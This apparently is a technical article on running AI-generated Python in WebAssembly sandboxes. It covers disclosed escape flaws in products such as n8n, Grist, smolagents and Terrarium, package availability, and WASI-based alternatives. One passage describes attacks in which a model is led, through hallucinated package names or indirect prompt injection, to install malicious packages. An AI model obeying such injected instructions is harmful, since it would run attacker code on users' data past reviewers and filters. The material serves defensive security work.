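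The tests also do not show that attackers have used the flaws. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation of the n8n flaw, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-68668* (2025). It also recorded none for Grist or the first Terrarium flaw, according to two entries in GCVE's public vulnerability database, *pyodide sandbox option is insecure* (2026) and *CVE-2026-5752* (2026). CISA made each assessment on the day the official record appeared, so it would not include later attacks. For Grist, GCVE also gives a forecast, dated 18 October 2026, of about a 0.5% chance of exploitation within 30 days.

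### The host runtime and its credentials

An escaped script's permissions depend first on the host runtime. On Node.js it normally has all the permissions of the host's account, and under Deno it has only those that the developer granted. Node.js now has a permission model, which Willison mentions but Tokarev and Pearl overlook when they describe Node.js as having none. An operator has to turn the model on, so an application that simply loads Pyodide in Node.js gets no protection from it.

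The damage also depends on what the host process can reach. Suppose the same escape works in two programs that run Pyodide on Node.js: a student's project on a laptop and the automated job that publishes a popular Python package. The script can perform the same operations in both, but it may find only coursework on the laptop, while in the publishing job it may find the token that authorises new releases. An attacker with that token could send altered code to everyone who installs the package.

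Removing the publishing token from the test job protects the token from a flaw in Pyodide, Node.js or the container. The team can then publish from a second job that runs no untrusted code.

### n8n: a separate runner

n8n users build workflows from steps, including a Code node that runs code they write themselves. A workflow might fetch new orders from an online shop, add them up in Python and send the total to an accounting system. n8n holds the credentials for both services. In the vulnerable versions, a script that escaped Pyodide ran with the permissions of the n8n service, so it could obtain those credentials even though the calculation needed only a list of numbers.

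The attacker needed an account with permission to create or change workflows, according to GitHub's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node* (2025). The vulnerability may not matter much to someone who runs n8n alone. In a company where several departments share one installation, it could give an employee in one department access to every other department's services.

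n8n replaced Pyodide instead of trying to repair its restrictions. Version 1.111.0 introduced a separate runner for ordinary Python, and version 2.0.0 made it the default. Tokarev and Pearl date the repair to October 2025, but GitHub lists every version from 1.0.0 up to 2.0.0 as affected. The runner was optional at first, and operators had to set two environment variables to use it. Someone who upgraded to 1.111.0 without setting them was still running Python in Pyodide. Operators who could not switch could turn off Python in the Code node, or turn off the node altogether.

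A separate runner keeps the script out of the process that holds the credentials, even without WebAssembly. But the runner also needs its own limits, because a script may still be able to read the main service's files if the runner uses the same account on the same machine.

### Grist: from Node.js to Deno

Grist lets server operators choose how to isolate spreadsheet formulas, and the flaw affected only servers set to use Pyodide. On those servers, opening a malicious document could start programs, even if the person opening it did not write or approve any code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pyodide Sandbox Escape Enables Remote Code Execution in Grist-Core* reports that Grist's users include French public bodies and more than 1,000 higher-education organisations, but not how many used the Pyodide option.

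Grist's developers doubted this option from the start. In notes accompanying the code, Grist Labs put "sandbox" in quotation marks because "pyodide isn't built with sandboxing in mind". It explained that Pyodide was written for browsers, which do the sandboxing themselves. It added that Node.js might expose many of its functions to Python, and that there might be routes the developer had not found.

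The alternative was gVisor, which was harder to install and slower to start. In a forum thread, *What is best suited as sandbox, between GVisor and Pyodide?*, a Grist developer explained that the team reduced the delay by starting the formula engine once inside gVisor, saving a snapshot of the running engine and making later copies from that snapshot. The developer agreed that Pyodide was easier to install but called its level of security "a bit of a question mark".

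Grist 1.7.9 runs Pyodide under Deno by default. Tokarev and Pearl date the change to December 2025, about a month before the official record appeared on 22 January 2026. Deno limits what a script can do if it escapes Pyodide, but Grist's configuration still lets the script read environment variables. Operators who keep passwords there should move them or use gVisor, which the official record also recommends for operators who have not upgraded.

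GitHub, which issued the record for the Grist vulnerability, rated its severity 9.1, assuming that the attack is difficult but needs no action from a user. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 9.6, assuming that the attack is easy but requires someone to open the document. Neither score reflects how many operators had selected Pyodide.

### smolagents: a removed executor

smolagents is a framework from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an agent acts by writing Python. A component called an executor runs the code. In version 1.20.0 Hugging Face added WasmExecutor, which used Pyodide and Deno, and announced it as "a secure, sandboxed WebAssembly environment".

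In its announcement of version 1.21.0, Hugging Face warned that the default executor, which runs code locally, was not fully isolated. It advised developers running untrusted code to use Docker containers, the cloud service E2B or the WebAssembly executor. A developer who followed this advice could therefore have chosen the vulnerable WebAssembly executor specifically for security.

Deno gave little protection here because smolagents allowed it to start other programs, which in effect disabled Deno's sandbox. Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, the reference page for version 1.25.0, nevertheless describes the default permissions as the minimum needed and the isolation guarantees as "strong".

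Tokarev and Pearl give two dates for the executor's removal, early 2026 and May 2026. According to the package listing *smolagents 1.25.0*, Hugging Face released that version on 14 May 2026 with the executor still in it, so the removal came later. The next version, 1.26.0, is probably the first without it. Teams that have pinned version 1.25.0 or earlier may still be using the vulnerable executor.

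The scale of the exposure is unclear. The smolagents package had about 586,000 downloads in a month, but that figure includes repeated and automated installations, and developers had to select the WebAssembly executor themselves.

Developers who used the executor that Hugging Face removed now have to choose a replacement. The remaining remote options include Docker and three cloud services, E2B, Modal and Blaxel. Returning to the local executor would be the simplest change, but it could easily be worse for hostile code than the removed one, because it relies on restricting imports and built-in functions and has no separate Deno process around it. Hugging Face still calls the local executor "suitable for running untrusted code" on the same reference page, despite the earlier warning.

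### Terrarium and langchain-sandbox: archived projects

Cohere, a language-model company, built Terrarium to run data-analysis code from users or models. Terrarium ran Pyodide and Node.js inside a container, which gave it an outer boundary that n8n's design lacked. Jeremy Brown found the first flaw, CVE-2026-5752, with the help of AI tools. The flaw let Python code reach the rest of Node.js through an object that Terrarium supplied.

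CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, reported in *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) that an attacker could run commands as root, the account with full permissions inside the container. The attacker could then contact databases and internal services on the container's network. The container still separated this code from the rest of the machine, though CERT/CC warned that an attacker might be able to break out of it. Using an ordinary account and removing network access would have made the container a stronger barrier.

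Sources disagree about whether Cohere fixed the flaw in Terrarium. The Hacker News reported that a patch was unlikely because nobody was actively maintaining the project. CERT/CC says in a note revised on 24 April 2026 that Cohere released a patch, version 1.0.1, and that this is the final version. The official record for the flaw, which GCVE reproduces, lists 1.0.1 as affected. Tokarev and Pearl agree with CERT/CC that 1.0.1 fixed this flaw, and CERT/CC's account is probably correct because it had been in contact with Cohere.

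Operators should not rely on version 1.0.1, because it still contains the second flaw, CVE-2026-61522. Tokarev and Pearl had reported that flaw to Cohere too, but Cohere archived the project without fixing it. In a note that covers only the first flaw, CERT/CC advises users either to upgrade to 1.0.1 or to switch to another product, but only switching removes both flaws. Switching is more urgent for anyone who offers Terrarium over a network, because the version that Tokarev and Pearl tested accepted code without a login.

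LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, also archived its sandbox. It had announced langchain-sandbox as a way to "safely run untrusted Python" without Docker or a remote service. Its instructions warned that the protection depended on the permissions the developer gave Deno. Tokarev and Pearl report reaching a system function that Deno's permission for starting programs did not control. If so, careful settings might not have been enough. However, Tokarev and Pearl do not explain what the function could do to the host, and the finding has no CVE number.

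LangChain archived its sandbox repository on 14 January 2026, sixteen days before Pydantic archived mcp-run-python. In the repository's notice, LangChain advises against any production use and recommends sandbox services or model providers' code-execution features. Tokarev and Pearl say the archiving came after their report, but LangChain does not mention a vulnerability in the notice. The sandbox also took a few seconds to start for each run, which may have contributed to the decision.

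LangChain has archived the langchain-sandbox repository, but on PyPI it still describes the package as "a secure environment" and does not repeat the repository's notice. A developer who finds the package there, or a coding agent that installs packages by itself, could start using it without learning that LangChain has abandoned it.

### stlite and cibuildwheel: isolation left to the deployer

The maintainers of stlite and cibuildwheel made no code changes in response to the reports. Both teams held that whoever deploys the software is responsible for isolating it.

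stlite runs applications made with Streamlit, a Python framework for dashboards and other data tools. Developers can put such an application on a web page or package it for the desktop with Electron, which combines a browser and Node.js in one program. By default, the desktop version runs Python in Electron's sandboxed browser process. An optional setting moves Pyodide into Node.js so that the application can open folders on the user's disk, and an escape then has the application's permissions.

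The maintainers' position is reasonable for most stlite applications. The Python code comes from the application's developer, and people who install a desktop program already trust its developer with their files. A compromised package could still abuse that trust, as it could in any Python desktop program. The position would be harder to defend for an application that lets a language model write and run new code, because the user has not chosen to trust that code.

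cibuildwheel builds Python packages for different operating systems and tests them before release. Support for Pyodide is experimental, and maintainers have to request it. Tokarev and Pearl's concern is that someone could hide malicious code in a package's tests, escape from Pyodide and steal the credentials for publishing the package. They compare the possible effect to the attack on xz-utils, a widely used compression tool, in which an attacker inserted a backdoor through the build process.

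The risk is real, but Pyodide contributes little to it. cibuildwheel also tests packages for Windows and macOS, where the tests run in ordinary Python with no sandbox. A malicious test could steal the same credentials there. Tokarev and Pearl recommend temporary containers without network access and short-lived tokens. Both measures would help on every platform, not just the one that a fix to Pyodide would protect.

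Tokarev and Pearl claim that all seven products used lists of forbidden names, but their accounts of stlite and cibuildwheel describe no such list. The escapes show that Pyodide on Node.js is not a security barrier, but neither project seems to have relied on it as one the way Terrarium did.

### Who is responsible for isolation

One view is that the fault lies in Pyodide. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reported the research under a headline about "One Pyodide Flaw", although the article describes the problem as architectural. Pyodide includes ctypes and the JavaScript bridge by default, which makes it easy to rely on it as a security boundary by mistake. Several experienced teams have done so, and a safer default or a prominent warning would probably help.

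Security databases do not treat the escapes as a flaw in Pyodide, however. The records for n8n, Grist and Terrarium list those products as the affected software, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026) lists mcp-run-python. Snyk's *pyodide* lists no known security issues for the Pyodide package. The functions that enabled the escapes were working as intended.

Another view is that the products misused a tool whose maintainers never promised isolation. In *Pyodide*, FOSS United briefly describes it as a Python distribution for the browser and Node.js, without mentioning security. Tokarev and Pearl report no response from Pyodide's maintainers, and none of the advisories quotes one. But a developer could reasonably take encouragement from Chatham's description of Emscripten as a secure way to run untrusted Python, or from the EuroPython abstract's mention of safe code execution for AI.

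Tokarev and Pearl focus on how developers describe their products. They accept that a library can leave isolation to its users if its documentation clearly says so. If a product offers an isolated environment, its developers should explain which attackers it is meant to stop, what it assumes about the host and which other protections it needs.

This is the most convincing of the three positions, because the product's developers choose the host and its permissions. Hugging Face let Deno start programs, and a developer who chose WasmExecutor because of its description had little reason to check for that. Grist Labs knew enough about Pyodide's limits to put "sandbox" in quotation marks in its own notes, yet it offered operators Pyodide as a value for a setting named `GRIST_SANDBOX_FLAVOR`. cibuildwheel has a much better case for leaving isolation to its users, because people choose it to build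 packages, not to contain hostile code.

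## Native packages and what is missing

cibuildwheel exists because many Python packages contain compiled code and need a separate build for every platform. These are called native packages. A pure-Python package contains only Python source files, which the interpreter can run on any platform, so it usually works in Pyodide unchanged. Pyodide's guide for package authors suggests trying to install such a package straight from PyPI before attempting a special build.

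Narwhals, a library that lets one program work with several kinds of data table, is pure Python. Anaconda, a company that hosts package indexes, including Pyodide's, lists a single wheel for version 1.42.1:

```
narwhals-1.42.1-py3-none-any.whl
```

The last three parts of the name mean Python 3, no particular binary interface and any platform, so the same file works on a Windows laptop, a Linux server and Pyodide.

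pydantic-core, the part of Pydantic's data-checking library that is written in Rust, is a native package. Anaconda lists separate Pyodide wheels of the same version for Python 3.13 and 3.14:

```
pydantic_core-2.41.5-cp313-cp313-pyemscripten_2025_0_wasm32.whl
pydantic_core-2.41.5-cp314-cp314-pyemscripten_2026_0_wasm32.whl
```

Neither file can replace the other, and neither works in ordinary Python on Windows or Linux. Pydantic published 119 wheels for one release of pydantic-core to cover different operating systems, processors and Python versions. On an ordinary computer the installer picks the right file without the user noticing, but in Pyodide the right file may not exist.

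A wheel labeled for any platform can still depend on a native package. Polars is a fast alternative to pandas, and the main wheel of version 2.1.0 has the same `py3-none-any` label as Narwhals. But the compiled code is in separate packages, which Polars' *Blazingly fast DataFrame library* describes as dependencies of the main one. Polars therefore works in Pyodide only if one of those packages has a Pyodide build.

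### What a native build has to match

Pyodide loads a package's compiled code as an additional WebAssembly module that shares the interpreter's linear memory. The module and the interpreter call each other's functions directly, so they must follow the same application binary interface (ABI), which sets rules such as how a function receives its arguments and how an error travels back through a chain of calls. If their ABIs differ, the package may fail to load or fail later while running.

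On Linux, a wheel built for an older system normally works on a newer one. Emscripten does not guarantee this compatibility, even between minor updates. In the forum thread *PEP 783*, Chatham explained that Emscripten 5.0.1 and 5.0.2 are, in principle, completely unrelated platforms. Some compiler settings also change the ABI, so two packages built with the same version of Emscripten may still be incompatible.

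*PEP 783* (Chatham, 2025), a proposal to Python's developers, suggested fixing these choices once for each new version of Python. The resulting platform, called PyEmscripten, specifies the compiler version, the C libraries already built into the interpreter, how errors are handled and how a package finds other libraries. It also forbids packages from using threads. The 2026 platform, which Pyodide uses with Python 3.14, requires Emscripten 5.0.3.

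Each new Python version therefore brings a new platform, and every native package needs another build. On Linux, some projects avoid this by using a restricted part of Python's C interface that stays the same between versions. For example, DuckDB, a database engine that runs inside a Python program, publishes one set of wheels for Python 3.12 and later versions. Chatham pointed out that this saves no work in Pyodide, because the platform changes along with Python.

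Rust packages also need a matching version of the Rust compiler. *Building PyO3/Maturin Rust Extension Modules as WebAssembly Wheels for Pyodide* (Willison, 2026) lists a nightly version of Rust (a daily test build) and a particular compiler flag among the requirements. Pydantic's build for Python 3.13 uses the nightly from 1 February 2025. A project that needs newer Rust features can try a later nightly, but Pydantic warns that this may fail.

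Some packages need code changes because Pyodide cannot start threads or processes. If a package relies on a C library that Linux normally supplies, someone has to compile that library for PyEmscripten as well. Build scripts may also need changes. xlwings, which makes a tool for using Python in Excel, had to patch DuckDB's build script for *duckdb-pyodide*, its build of DuckDB for Pyodide. The script treated Emscripten as an ordinary Unix system and passed an option that the linker did not recognise.

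### From one collection to PyPI

PyPI used to reject native wheels for Pyodide, so Pyodide's maintainers compiled popular packages themselves and hosted the results. Their collection had 255 packages when Chatham wrote the first draft of PEP 783 in spring 2025, and later grew to more than 300. They had to review each new package by hand. In the announcement of Pyodide 314.0, they described this as a major bottleneck. A project could also host its own Pyodide wheels on another site, but this made them harder to install.

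Python's developers accepted *PEP 783*, and PyPI added support for PyEmscripten wheels on 21 April 2026. Pyodide 314.0 came out in June. Package developers can now publish a Pyodide wheel on PyPI alongside their Windows, macOS and Linux wheels, without waiting for Pyodide's maintainers.

On 13 June 2026 Willison searched PyPI's public records and found 28 packages with the new PyEmscripten wheels. They include a dummy test package, two versions of the machine-learning package ONNX, and a small package that Willison had just published to test the system. They also include pydantic-core, but none of the main data-analysis libraries, which still came from Pyodide's own collection. PyPI's file lists for NumPy 2.5.5, published on 15 November, and DuckDB 2.0.1, published on 20 November, still contain no PyEmscripten wheel.

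NumPy may be close to publishing a PyEmscripten wheel. Anaconda lists one among the test builds for NumPy 2.6, but it is for Python 3.13 and would not work in Pyodide 314.

The new arrangement removes a queue but moves the work of building packages to hundreds of separate projects, some of which have little reason to do it. Pydantic calls its process "pretty convoluted" and hopes that better tools will simplify it. It had to select compiler versions for each Python release, set the platform label by hand for older releases, and leave out test packages that don't work in Pyodide. DuckDB's developers supported a Pyodide build and later dropped it. An operator who depends on a less popular native package should check that its developers intend to keep building it for Pyodide.

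### Which data-analysis libraries work

The table lists Pyodide builds of nine libraries that a model is likely to choose for data analysis. Pyodide may have added newer builds since the dates shown.

| Library | Pyodide build | For Python | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy | 2.4.3 | 3.14 | Anaconda, 2026 |
| pandas | 3.0.2 | 3.14 | Anaconda, 2026 |
| SciPy | 1.17.1 | 3.14 | Anaconda, 2026 |
| scikit-learn | 1.7.0 | 3.13 | Anaconda, 2026 |
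| Matplotlib | Available in 2024; current version unclear | Unclear | Bachmann and colleagues, 2024 |
| Polars | 1.18.0, later withdrawn | 3.12 | Anaconda, 2025 |
| DuckDB | 1.1.2; a separate build of 1.5.0 from xlwings | 3.12; 3.13 | Anaconda, 2025; xlwings, 2026 |
| PyTorch | None | None | xlwings, 2026 |
| TensorFlow | None | None | xlwings, 2026 |

The first three cover most everyday analysis, such as totals, averages, correlations and statistical tests. The scikit-learn listing predates Pyodide 314, so it does not show whether a Python 3.14 build exists. A developer should try importing scikit-learn or Matplotlib in the exact Pyodide version the application will use before relying on either package.

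Pyodide's package versions can also be older than the ones on PyPI. NumPy 2.5.5 was current in November, while Pyodide's index had 2.4.3 a few months earlier. A program written for the newer version could import NumPy and then fail when it calls a function that 2.4.3 lacks. A developer can reduce this problem by telling the model the packages' version numbers as well as their names.

Pyodide can also drop packages it once supported. Carsten reports in the forum thread *Polars in Pyodide* that Pyodide included Polars in version 0.27, removed it in 0.28 and had not restored it in 0.29. An application that upgraded Pyodide for a security fix or a newer Python would have lost Polars. Developers can catch such losses before an upgrade by running a short test that imports every package the model is told it can use.

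The xlwings build of DuckDB shows that a difficult package can work well in Pyodide once someone has ported it. In a test run inside Pyodide, 2,490 of DuckDB's tests passed and 307 were skipped. But xlwings had first excluded the tests that need threads, other processes or packages missing from Pyodide, so the result overstates how closely the build matches ordinary DuckDB. DuckDB also cannot download extensions in Pyodide, though the build includes a few common ones, such as support for JSON and Parquet files.

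PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two main libraries for neural networks, are much harder to port. A participant in a 2024 GitHub discussion, *In the future will it be possible to run multiprossing, parallelism*, had tried several times to build PyTorch for Pyodide. They saw no fundamental barrier to a CPU-only version, but found the build system too complex for anyone who did not know it well. Using a graphics card would also require PyTorch's or TensorFlow's developers to support WebGPU, the browser's interface to graphics hardware.

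The PyPI page for *torch-pyodide* describes a package that imitates part of PyTorch's interface and runs its calculations through WebGPU. Scripts load it with `import torch`, as they would the real library. Simple programs may run unchanged, but one that needs a missing function will fail after the import succeeds.

### When an import fails

Suppose a user uploads orders.csv and asks for the average order in each region. The model chooses DuckDB, which can query the file directly:

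```python
import duckdb

duckdb.sql("SELECT region, avg(amount) FROM '/orders.csv' GROUP BY region")
```

If the application has not installed a DuckDB build, the first line raises `ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'duckdb'`. The application adds this message to the model's input and asks it to continue. The model can then rewrite the program with pandas:

```python
import pandas as pd

pd.read_csv("/orders.csv").groupby("region")["amount"].mean()
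```

The second program gives the same averages, so the failed import only adds one model call. If an application normally makes two calls per question, one to write the program and one to explain its result, 100 questions take 200 calls. If ten of the first programs import a missing library and one rewrite fixes each, the total rises to 210. The operator runs only 5% more calls, but the ten affected users wait for three calls instead of two. In DSPy's recursive language models, each failed import also uses one of the 20 rounds.

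These figures are illustrative. The real rate depends on the model, the task and the instructions, so an operator should log and count failed imports. The log also shows which missing library causes the most failures and would be the most useful to add.

The error message is the same whether a package has not been installed or has no Pyodide build. Carsten got this message for Polars, then reinstalled Python and the code editor and upgraded the publishing software before discovering that Pyodide no longer included the library. A model could likewise make several calls trying to install a package that cannot work. The application can prevent this by replacing the message with one such as "DuckDB is not available here; use pandas."

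A better approach is to prevent the first failure by listing the available libraries in the model's input. The list takes only a sentence, and DSPy already describes Pyodide's limits to the model in a similar way. The application can also check the program's import statements against the list before running it, which finds most missing libraries before the program has changed any files or variables.

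Code rewritten to avoid a missing package may run without errors but behave differently. If a user asks for a neural network to sort customer reviews into complaints and praise, a model without PyTorch might count words such as "broken" and "excellent" instead. The resulting program could easily misread "not excellent". The model should tell the user that it changed the method, and the application should send work that needs PyTorch to a container with ordinary Python.

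### Installing packages that a model names

When an import fails, an application could install whatever package the model named. This avoids having to rewrite some scripts, but it means the model's output determines whose code runs. A package has the same access as the script that imports it, including access to the script's data and anything the script can reach through the bridge to JavaScript.

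Even without an attack, the model might misspell a package name or invent one that sounds plausible. If nobody has registered that name on PyPI, the installation fails. But an attacker who anticipates the mistake can register the name and publish malicious code under it, which the same request would then install. An attacker could also use indirect prompt injection to tell the model to install a particular package, which would keep most of the harmful code out of the program that the user or a filter sees.

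The name in an import statement does not reliably identify the package's publisher. The torch-pyodide package is openly described as an imitation, but `import torch` looks the same whether the code comes from that package, PyTorch's developers or someone else. An installer that guesses a package name from an import statement can therefore install the wrong package.

PyPI does not check that packages are safe. A notice on its DuckDB page describes the site as "a repository for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them". PyPI does verify that some files, including wheels for NumPy and DuckDB, came from the publisher named on the page. This helps detect a file from the wrong source, but a malicious publisher can also sign a malicious package.

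Chatham's draft of PEP 783 states that the proposal has no security implications. That is fair for a file-naming rule, and anyone could already publish a malicious pure-Python package. But the change to PyPI lets native packages reach Pyodide users without the maintainers' manual review. That review was probably not a full security audit, although a person did look at each package. Compiled code can also call functions inside the WebAssembly program directly, so an operator who blocks ctypes cannot assume this restricts native packages.

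The draft also claims that testing a wheel by importing it into Pyodide carries no security risk, because Pyodide can run in a strongly sandboxed environment. This is true only if the developer uses such an environment, and Node.js without further restrictions is not one.

For most applications, the safest choice is a fixed set of packages that the operator has approved. Pyodide reads package versions from a lock file, and Pyodide's developers provide a tool for managing it. The operator can list approved versions in the lock file, host the wheels on the application's own server and block access to PyPI. A model can request any other package by name, and the application can refuse or pass the request to a person.

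A fixed set of packages is less suitable for a general notebook, whose users may expect to install anything. The application can still install packages in a separate step before it loads private data, as Pydantic's retired server did before running the model's code. This protects the data during installation, but a package's code runs again when the script imports it, so the script and its packages also need to run without network access once the data is loaded.

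## CPython and MicroPython in standalone WebAssembly engines

Pyodide always needs a JavaScript runtime, and a script that misuses the bridge to JavaScript gets that runtime's permissions. CPython's developers also maintain a build that needs no JavaScript. It targets WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, and runs directly in engines such as Wasmtime. Wasmtime comes from the Bytecode Alliance, the non-profit that leads WASI's development, and Python applications can use it as a library from PyPI.

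Without JavaScript, the operator has much less to restrict. CPython 3.14 uses WASI 0.1, which defines fewer than 50 functions for tasks such as reading files, getting the time and generating random numbers. None of them starts a program or runs code in another language. Even a script that searches through Python's internal objects or corrupts the interpreter can reach only the functions that the host has supplied, so the operator doesn't need a list of forbidden Python names. Pydantic rates the security of this arrangement as "strict" and that of Pyodide as "poor".

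### How directory grants work

WASI's functions for opening files take a handle to a directory and a path within it. Before the interpreter starts, the host opens the directories it wants to share and gives each one a name inside the sandbox. For example, the host might share /srv/job-17 as /data. When a script opens /data/readings.csv, the C library inside the module passes the engine the handle for /data and the path readings.csv, and the engine opens /srv/job-17/readings.csv. The script has no handle to the host's other directories, so it can't open files in them.

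The engine must also stop a script from leaving a shared folder through a path containing `..` or a symbolic link. Unlike Deno, Wasmtime is designed to refuse links that lead out of the folder. The interpreter gets only the environment variables that the host lists.

Code that is granted a folder can access everything in it, including files that other programs add during the run. The PyPI page for *micropython-wasm*, a sandbox built on Wasmtime, therefore advises against sharing a home directory, a project's main folder or a shared temporary folder with untrusted code. It is safer to create a new folder for each job and copy in only the files the job needs.

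### One run from start to finish

Suppose a user uploads three electricity readings, 12, 15 and 9 kilowatt-hours, and asks for the total. The application saves them as readings.csv in a folder named job-17, and the model writes this script:

```python
import csv

with open("/data/readings.csv") as f:
    print(sum(int(row["kwh"]) for row in csv.DictReader(f)))
```

The application can run it with code like this:

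```python
from wasmtime import Config, Engine, Linker, Module, Store, WasiConfig

config = Config()
config.consume_fuel = True
engine = Engine(config)
module = Module.from_file(engine, "python.wasm")
linker = Linker(engine)
linker.define_wasi()

wasi = WasiConfig()
wasi.argv = ("python", "-c", script)
wasi.env = [("PYTHONHOME", "/")]
wasi.preopen_dir("python-files", "/")   # standard library: make read-only
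wasi.preopen_dir("job-17", "/data")     # user's data: make read-only
wasi.stdout_file = "output.txt"

store = Store(engine)
store.set_limits(memory_size=256 * 1024 * 1024)
store.set_fuel(2_000_000_000)
store.set_wasi(wasi)

instance = linker.instantiate(store, module)
instance.exports(store)["_start"](store)
```

Module.from_file checks the Python interpreter and compiles it to machine code. An application can do this once and save the result, which makes later starts much faster. The linker connects the interpreter's imports to Wasmtime's WASI functions. The WasiConfig object then gives this run access to the script, one environment variable and two folders. Both folders need Wasmtime's read-only setting, which this example omits. Without it, a script could change the standard library and affect every later run that loads the same files.

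The store holds the state of one run, including its linear memory, which the example limits to 256 MiB. Calling `_start` launches CPython, which runs the script, writes 36 to output.txt and exits. The application reads the file and then discards the store, along with all the script's variables. If the script raises an exception, CPython exits with an error code, and the application can read the traceback from a second output file.

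Wasmtime limits computation with fuel, which it deducts as a module executes instructions, and it stops the module when no fuel is left. Willison tried this in 2023 with a build of Python 3.11 and a limit of 400 million units. Printing "hello world" once used about 231 million units, nearly all of it presumably for starting the interpreter. Querying the bundled SQLite database for its version used 382 million, and a loop that printed the greeting 10,000 times ran out of fuel. Fuel units don't correspond to a fixed number of seconds, so an operator has to measure how much fuel typical scripts use before choosing a limit.

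A script uses no fuel while it waits for a host function. Wasmtime can also interrupt a module after a set time, but a slow host function still needs its own time limit. The memory limit covers only linear memory, not the memory that Wasmtime or the application uses. Even so, these controls largely address Pydantic's complaint that Deno had no good way to stop a script from using up the machine's memory.

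### What CPython lacks under WASI

According to Pydantic, creating a socket or starting a subprocess in the WASI build of Python 3.14.7 raises an OSError. Starting a thread raises a RuntimeError, and ctypes cannot be imported. Pyodide can fetch web pages through the browser, but a WASI script has no network access, so the application has to fetch any online data it needs.

Otherwise, the WASI build supports almost the full CPython language, and it has stronger official support than Pyodide. WASI became a Tier 2 platform in Python 3.13, one level above Emscripten, and test failures on a Tier 2 platform can delay a Python release. *PEP 816* (Cannon, 2025), written by one of the CPython developers who maintain the WASI build, sets out which versions of WASI each Python release supports.

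The WASI SDK contains the compiler and C library that developers use to build software for WASI. According to the proposal, new versions of WASI remain compatible with older ones, but code compiled with one version of the SDK may not link with code compiled with another. From Python 3.15, CPython's developers therefore choose a WASI version and an SDK version by the first beta release of each Python version, and normally keep both for the life of that Python version. Python 3.14 uses SDK 24. The maintainers skipped SDK versions 26 and 27 because a bug in them could make CPython hang, for example when a user left the interactive prompt.

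snarky.ca's *State of WASI support for CPython* (2026), a post on Cannon's blog, reported in March that Python's developers had accepted the proposal. The remaining work included a way to package the WASI build for distribution, and support for sockets. Cannon is skipping WASI 0.2, which introduced sockets, and waiting for version 0.3 and its support for threads. Once CPython has sockets, a script's lack of network access will depend on the host's settings instead of a missing feature. Operators should check those settings before they upgrade.

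### Why native packages are harder to add

Pure-Python packages work if the host puts them in a shared folder. Native packages are harder to add than in Pyodide, which can load a package's compiled code while the interpreter is running. CPython's WASI build doesn't support this kind of dynamic linking, so a developer has to build a new python.wasm that includes the package's native code.

Package developers also have no standard way to publish this code. PyPI accepts PyEmscripten wheels for Pyodide, but as of March 2026 Cannon had not yet written the proposal for a WASI wheel label. In the discussion *Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs) for WASI*, Cannon (2025) expected that projects would be able to upload WASI wheels even if pip could not install them as they were. Developers could still use such wheels in a custom build.

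componentize-py, a Bytecode Alliance tool, links native code in advance. It combines a Python application, its packages and the interpreter into one WebAssembly component, which is a module with a typed interface. This suits a program that a developer has finished writing. For model-written code, the developer would have to package a small program that receives scripts and executes them, and would still have to choose the native packages beforehand.

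HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, has an open-source project called boomslang that combines CPython 3.14 with NumPy, pandas, Matplotlib, Pillow and Pydantic. The Java version is a file of about 100 MB, and a Python version runs on Wasmtime. To make sandboxes start faster, HubSpot initialises the interpreter when it builds the package and saves a copy of the interpreter's memory. Each new sandbox starts from that copy. The application can also restore a used sandbox to this state, which removes one script's variables before the next script runs.

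Boomslang runs pandas without JavaScript, but whether its timeout stops a script depends on the engine. HubSpot claims in its documentation that a misbehaving script "cannot take down the JVM", the virtual machine that runs a Java application. But according to the same documentation, in the edition for the Chicory engine, a timeout doesn't stop a Python loop unless the loop calls a host function. Such a loop keeps one of ten threads busy, so ten of these scripts could block all further Python work. HubSpot suggests running fully untrusted code of this kind in a separate process. It has since replaced Chicory with Endive, which may behave differently. The Wasmtime version does stop a script when its time is up.

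Some applications need no third-party packages. Phoenix, Arize's tool for testing language-model applications, runs small Python scoring functions in WebAssembly on its own server. Arize's *WebAssembly* gives matching text patterns and reading JSON as examples. The functions cannot use the network, environment variables or third-party packages, so Arize directs users who need them to a hosted sandbox such as E2B.

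### micropython-wasm

MicroPython is a small implementation of Python 3 for microcontrollers, the simple computers inside devices such as sensors. Willison released micropython-wasm on 6 June 2026 to run MicroPython in Wasmtime, mainly as a sandbox for Datasette. Pyodide did not fit because Datasette runs in ordinary Python on a server, and Pyodide supports only browsers and Node.js as hosts. Willison also considered JavaScript engines, but most Python packages that embed one received little maintenance and came with warnings against running completely untrusted code.

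Willison began with six requirements:

| Requirement | What micropython-wasm provides |
|---|---|
| Installs from PyPI without extra steps | A 362 KB WebAssembly module inside the package, with Wasmtime as a dependency |
| Limits memory and processor use | A memory cap, a fuel limit and an optional time limit |
| Controls which files code can read and write | No files by default; the application can share one folder, read-only |
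| Controls network access | No network functions |
| Lets code call chosen host functions | Functions that the application registers by name |
| Robust, supported and documented | Detailed documentation, but only an alpha release |

The package meets the first five, although the application has to provide a function if scripts need to write files on the host. The sixth can only partly be judged now, because nobody can know in advance whether a new project will stay maintained.

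MicroPython supports ordinary functions, classes, exceptions and comprehensions, and the tests for micropython-wasm also cover the math, json and re modules. But it has only a small part of Python's standard library, and some of its objects behave differently from CPython's. The bundled build lacks zlib and the SHA-256 function in hashlib. It can't use NumPy or pandas, whose compiled code depends on CPython. It also identifies its platform as "linux", so a script that checks for Linux may try to use features that aren't there. `help("modules")` prints the available modules, which the application can list for the model.

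### How a blocked function keeps variables alive

The WebAssembly build of MicroPython has a single entry point, which starts the interpreter, runs a program and shuts the interpreter down, so variables don't persist from one program to the next. CPython's WASI build works the same way. Willison wanted an agent to define a variable in one step and use it in the next, so micropython-wasm keeps the first program running.

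That program is a short loop. It calls a host function to get the next piece of code, and the function blocks until the application submits some. The interpreter's variables stay in linear memory during the wait. When the application submits `x = 10`, the function returns that text, and the loop executes it, reports that it has finished, and calls the function again. If the next two pieces are `x += 5` and `print(x * 2)`, the script prints 30. The interpreter runs in a background thread, so the application can do other work while the interpreter waits.

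Each piece of code gets a new supply of fuel. If one piece uses it all, Wasmtime stops the whole interpreter and the agent loses every variable from the session, which doesn't happen with an ordinary Python exception.

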